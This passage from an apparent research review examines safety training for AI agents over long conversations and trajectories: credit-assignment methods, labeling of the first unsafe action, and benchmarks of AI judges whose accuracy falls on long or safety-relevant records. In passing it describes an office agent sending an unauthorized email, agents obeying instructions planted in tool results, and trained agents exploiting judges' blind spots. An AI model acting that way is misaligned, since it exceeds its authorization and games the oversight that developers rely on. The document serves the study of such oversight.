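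Each cause would produce a different pattern of failures. If the setting causes them, they will already be common at turn 1 wherever tools or code are present. If instructions lose influence over a long conversation, failures will become more common with length even when earlier turns contain no mistakes, and repeating the rule will reverse the increase. If the model is repeating its own earlier mistakes, failures will become more common only when earlier turns contain mistakes. A test for drifting character would also compare the model's responses to the same message after a conversation about grief and after an equally long one about code.

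Existing studies cover parts of this grid.

| Study | What it varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Turns, and errors in earlier answers | Arithmetic at each turn |
| Menon and colleagues | Which agent wrote the earlier record | Loyalty to a goal at each step |
| Gamage | Turns, tokens and tool definitions | Obedience to rules of style |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Amount, type and position of padding | Refusals of harmful agent tasks |
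| Lu and colleagues | Subject and turn | Position on the assistant axis |
| *Tool Specifications Matter* | Chat or agent format | Refusals of the same requests |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answer format and training mixture | Misaligned answers on one turn |

Only three of the measurements in the table concern harmful conduct or refusals, and none of those three experiments varies the number of turns. Lu and colleagues also counted harmful answers, but in separate tests with a fixed number of turns. Among the experiments on multi-turn attacks, the MT-AgentRisk test used unrelated tasks as padding to vary the number of turns without adding harmful content, but it reported only whether the whole attack succeeded. The STAR test varied the history before a fixed request, but it did not involve tools. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tracked safety through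 each conversation and found that it sometimes declined even when the user's measured pressure did not increase. This suggests that length may contribute, but the researchers state that they did not isolate it as the cause.

Methods for filling the gaps exist, but researchers designed them to study ordinary competence. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits one instruction across several messages, which changes the number of turns but not the information. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varies the length of conversations about true-or-false questions and describes existing evidence on length as scant. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the same user messages but altered assistant replies, and includes a control of matching length. The replies can be altered one turn at a time. Applied to harmful agent tasks, this last method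 could show whether an agent that fails at step 40 is following its own earlier steps or would have failed after any record of that length.

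## Whether whole conversations and trajectories can be judged reliably

Developers can train only on what someone can score. If a judge reads all 45 steps of the office agent's record but misses the unauthorized email, the agent learns the same wrong lesson as it would from a labeler who saw only the email.

Longer records reveal more failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports tests of agents in the same 180 scenarios, first with a four-turn limit and then with a ten-turn limit. The share of runs that an AI judge rated unsafe rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent. In scenarios about instability over long tasks, it rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent.

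Longer units also yield fewer labels from the same amount of text. Two ten-turn dialogues with 300-token replies contain 6,000 tokens of the model's writing. Comparing the finished dialogues produces one label, while comparing two candidate replies at each of ten turns produces ten.

### Preferences between complete conversations

Lang and colleagues gave an early formal account of how a model can learn from one label per pair of conversations. They argue that single-turn labels can be misleading as well as laborious to collect. A rater can't know whether a clarifying question was better than a direct answer until the user has replied and the model has used the reply. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a good strategy.

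Their method generates two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. A value function then passes this final judgment back to each turn. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the value of giving reply $y_h$ at turn $h$ is

$$Q(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(x_{H+1}\succ\pi')\mid x_h,y_h\big],$$

where $x_h$ is the conversation so far, $x_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation, and $\pi'$ is the policy that produces the conversations for comparison. In words, $Q$ is the chance that a conversation continuing from this reply will beat one that $\pi'$ conducts from the beginning. $V(x_h)$ is the same chance before the model has chosen its reply, and the difference $Q-V$ is the reply's advantage.

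Suppose that before the third reply, a teacher's conversation has a 50 percent chance of winning, so $V=0.5$. If asking what confuses the student leads to a win 65 percent of the time, the question has an advantage of 0.15, even though nobody rated it. Lecturing instead, if it leads to a win only 40 percent of the time, has an advantage of −0.10. A second network learns to estimate these values, with one number per turn.

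The model competes against itself, so the standard rises as the model improves. Lang and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the method converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

The experiment tested the method with a simulated teacher and student. Google's Gemini model wrote conversations in which the student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, that the teacher didn't know about. Two small language models learned to play the two roles from these conversations. Gemini Ultra then compared finished lessons, and the preference model learned from its choices.

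The researchers also trained teachers on single turns in two ways. In the first, the judge compared two replies at a given turn, considering their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the second, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply and had the judge compare the finished lessons, but still trained the model as if each turn were a separate problem.

Training on whole conversations worked better than training on single turns. When both teachers were trained with an ordinary reward model, Gemini Ultra rated the whole-conversation teacher better 55 percent of the time for models with 770 million parameters and 82 percent for models with 3 billion. With the new algorithm, the figures were 72 and 95 percent. For the smaller model, most of the advantage therefore came from the algorithm rather than the longer unit.

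The results give less support to the argument about clarifying questions. When a smaller AI judge compared two single-turn teachers, the one whose labels took the rest of the lesson into account won only 48.5 percent of comparisons, so this information evidently did not make the labels more useful. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated as the model changes, because they describe how an earlier version would have continued the conversation.

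In another experiment, a model played a car dealer trying to get a high price. It did as well learning from comparisons between conversations (58.6) as from the price itself (58.4), so a preference can contain enough information to replace a numerical reward.

The models were very small, and AI systems played the students and judged the lessons. The task was teaching, where one dull reply does little harm, whereas safety training has to catch rare, serious lapses in conversations that may otherwise be excellent.

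### Finding the action at fault

Many current methods learn from whole trajectories without a value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which MOSAIC uses, has the model make several attempts at the same task, known as rollouts. In its simple form, which *RTPO* (2026) analyzes, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its score minus the average of all $G$ rollouts:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j.$$

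Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of 0.25 and the failure has an advantage of −0.75. If the failed rollout contains ten actions and only the seventh caused the failure, training still applies −0.75 to all ten. *TrajEvolve* (2026) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, so all ten actions get about −1.73 instead.

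Some of these errors cancel out. If all four rollouts began by opening the same ledger, that action gets 0.25 three times and −0.75 once, which adds up to zero. But a correct action found only in the failed rollout, such as an extra check that the other three skipped, still gets −0.75. Careless actions in successful rollouts get 0.25 each.

The training signal can even point in the wrong direction for a particular turn. *RTPO* explains that rollouts from the same request may be in very different situations by a later turn. An agent that makes a mistake at step 2 but does the best it can at step 6 may still fail, and training will then discourage what it did at step 6. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) links giving every turn the same credit to unstable training and weaker results on long tasks.

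The model learns nothing from groups of attempts that all get the same score, and these groups become very common when failures are rare. If an agent acts safely in 98 percent of its attempts, only about 8 percent of groups of four will contain an unsafe attempt.

A critic is a second network that predicts, at each step, how well the task will turn out. It can give each action its own credit, equal to the change in the prediction. In the example with ten actions, a good critic would predict 0.75 until the seventh action and 0 after it, so the seventh action gets the entire −0.75. The value network that Lang and colleagues trained is a critic. *CAPO* (2026), which assigns credit to complete agent actions, reports consistent improvements on a range of tasks, though critics need additional memory during training.

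Other methods score steps without a critic. GiGPO (2025) does this by comparing rollouts that pass through the same situation. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 30 steps. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 73.9 percent of the tasks after GiGPO training and 49.3 percent after GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with GiGPO than with GRPO.

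The paper's method, FAULT, has the agent read the record of its finished attempt and list its errors, each with a type, a step number and an exact quotation. An automatic check discards any error whose quotation does not match the record. FAULT then uses past outcomes to estimate how much each type of error lowers the chance of success, and divides a limited penalty among the steps where the errors occurred. From the same starting model, the success rate was 91.0 percent with FAULT, 80.6 percent with GiGPO and 71.6 percent with GRPO.

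To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers had another AI model read 300 failed trajectories and mark the earliest step where a correction would most likely have saved the task. FAULT put its largest penalty on that step in 82 cases, compared with 21 for GiGPO, but still missed it in 73 percent of the failures.

FAULT scored 10.4 points higher than GiGPO on these tasks and 5.0 points higher on shopping tasks with up to 15 steps, but 2.7 points lower on search questions with at most four steps. This fits the idea that locating errors matters more as tasks get longer, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

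None of these tests measured safety, and FAULT would need changes to do so. It doesn't penalize a type of error that doesn't lower the chance of success. The office agent sent an unauthorized email but still cleared the backlog, so FAULT might treat the email as harmless unless the final score also covered safety.

### Labeling the first unsafe action

A more direct approach to safety is to penalize the first unsafe action, but someone has to identify it. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines it as the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out. Where no reliable label exists, GPT-5.1 proposes a step and two people review it independently. If the record does not clearly show which action was the first unsafe one, the researchers keep only the label for the whole trajectory.

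*StepSafe* (2026) marks a window for intervention instead of a single step, because stopping an agent too early can also be a mistake. Both projects use their labels to train separate monitors, so their results can't show whether penalizing an agent at the same steps would teach it to be safer.

*COMPASS* (2026) uses step-level labels to train search agents themselves. It pairs an unsafe action with a safe alternative that follows the same history, so the preference between them concerns only the step where the agent went wrong.

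Labels like these may miss harm that begins with innocent-looking preparation. *DreamGuard* excludes actions that merely look unsafe, which is a sensible way to avoid false alarms. But the first step of a multi-step hack may cause no concrete hazard by itself, and MONA is meant to discourage that kind of step.

### Testing judges on trajectories

All these methods need a judge that can tell a good trajectory from a bad one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, and in each pair two agents had the same task and tools. The judge picks the better trajectory, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

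The researchers ran several models on each task and kept both good attempts and natural mistakes. Together, these make up 70 percent of the trajectories. The researchers made the rest by introducing faults, such as a dropped constraint or a small change to the text of an excellent trajectory. A panel of three AI judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded cases that were still ambiguous after another review. They then paired strong trajectories with weaker ones, including some only one point apart, and kept a pair only if a separate AI judge agreed on which was better.

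In the safety category, the label depends on the worst unsafe episode. An agent gets the lowest score, 1, if it behaves well for 20 turns and then helps with something harmful, or if it refuses in words but makes a tool call that enables the harm. An agent that makes real progress towards harm before refusing gets a 2. SaFeR-Steer's reward only partly follows this rule, because it combines the worst turn's score with the average.

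Two people also compared 291 of the pairs independently. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for safety and 0.71 for complex planning. If both people chose each side about equally often, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 93 and 86 percent of pairs, well above the 73 percent that OpenAI's labelers reached on single replies. But the pairs had passed a filter that removed ambiguous cases, so the comparison doesn't show that trajectories are easier to judge.

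The table gives five judges' accuracy in percent. The first four are general language models that receive both trajectories at once, and the last is a reward model that scores each one separately. The average covers all seven benchmark categories, including three not shown.

| Judge | Hard multi-turn planning | Recovery from errors | Safety | Irrelevant or missing tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
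| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.7 | 74.9 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average score of the judges tested but was barely better than chance on safety, so a developer who chose a judge by its average could get one that is almost useless for judging safety. GPT-5 was the best on safety but no better than chance on the hardest planning tasks. Newer models may do better, but these gaps between categories are a reason to test a judge on the kind of mistake it will have to catch.

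The safety figures are also imprecise because that category has only 51 pairs, so GPT-5's true accuracy could plausibly be ten points higher or lower. The preferred safety trajectories averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with 2,200 for the rejected ones. A judge biased toward short trajectories might therefore score well, and one biased toward long trajectories might score below chance, as Qwen3-30B did.

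Wang and colleagues found signs that judges reward extra work. When a task needed no tools, the judges often preferred an agent that used some anyway to one that answered directly. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes testing for this bias directly by padding a good trajectory with useless steps and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version.

In long safety cases, judges often failed to penalize a violation that came after many helpful turns. This is the mistake a judge of the office agent is most likely to make, because 39 steps of good bookkeeping precede the email.

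Judges can also be more reliable about results than about the quality of a conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in multi-turn dialogue, agreement between an AI judge and people had a kappa of 0.68 on task completion. Agreement on five aspects of dialogue quality was 0.53, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

### Accuracy at different lengths

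According to Wang and colleagues, judges' accuracy falls sharply as trajectories get longer. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens of input, but above 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than chance. The general language models declined most steeply, probably because they had to read both trajectories at once. Reward models that scored each trajectory separately declined more gradually.

Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture.

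| Turns in the trajectory | General language models (%) | Reward models that give a score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

By this measure, the general language models did better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, while the reward models fell almost to chance. Both results can be true because a trajectory can have many tokens without many turns if its tools return long documents. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Most of the very short interactions concern irrelevant or missing tools, which many judges found difficult, and the longest concern planning and recovery from errors.

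The collapse above 32,000 tokens may also be based on only a few pairs. The longest single trajectory in the benchmark has just under 30,000 tokens, and the average pair has far fewer than 32,000 in total.

Other work supports the concern that length makes judging harder. In LongRM, an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues, many reward models became substantially less accurate as their inputs grew. *ATBench* (2026) provides 1,000 varied agent trajectories for testing whether judges can detect and diagnose safety risks that appear late or depend on earlier events.

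Better designs may reduce the problem. In *Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one part of a detector condenses the whole trajectory into a compact internal summary of the safety evidence, and another part judges the original record with that summary as a guide. The detector was up to 12.6 points more accurate than strong alternatives, and its performance fell less as the context grew. (The method is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the single-reply training method of that name.)

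### Experiments that would settle the question

A useful experiment would measure how often AI judges agree with human experts on records of different lengths that contain the same violation. Researchers could place the office agent's unauthorized email in records of 10, 40, 160 and 640 steps and fill the rest with real bookkeeping. In a matched set of records, the manager would approve the email beforehand. The AI judges and the experts would both judge the two sets, and the experts would have enough time and good search tools.

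The comparison should cover missed violations, false alarms, and whether the judge identifies the right step. Plan-RewardBench does not separate length from task type in this way, and its audit reports human agreement by category, not by length. If the experts also disagreed on the longest records, a better AI judge would not be enough, and developers would have to divide the work into pieces that people can check.

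A judge's accuracy also matters only if it leads to safer agents. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary tool use, where an agent made four attempts at each task and different judges picked the one to submit. Picking at random scored 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, nearly half of the possible improvement, while a judge with about 51 percent accuracy on Plan-RewardBench reached only 49.4. But picking from four finished attempts does little to expose a judge's weaknesses. An agent trained over thousands of updates has many more opportunities to find and exploit them.

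Agarwal and colleagues come closer to testing this in safety training. Their trained agent followed instructions planted in tool results 44 percent of the time when the judge labeled each trajectory as appropriate or inappropriate, compared with 33 percent when the judge compared two trajectories. That difference was larger than chance variation between training runs would explain, but most of the other safety differences were not. The judge also favored whichever trajectory came first, choosing it about 60 percent of the time in one run. Randomizing the order kept this bias from favoring any particular behavior, but the bias still added noise. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Kimi-K2 as the judge preserved most of the gains. However, not every model is an adequate judge, as Anthropic found with its regular preference model.

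The kind of error probably matters as much as the number of errors. If a judge picks the safer of two trajectories 70 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Another judge with the same accuracy might reliably catch early violations but miss every one that follows a long stretch of good work. Training would then never discourage late violations, and it could reinforce them along with the work around them.

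Researchers could test this by training copies of one agent with judges that are equally accurate but make different kinds of errors, then having experts review long records from each copy. If the copies were equally safe, developers could choose judges by overall accuracy. If the copy whose judge missed late violations committed more late violations, developers would need to know where in a trajectory a judge fails before using it for training.
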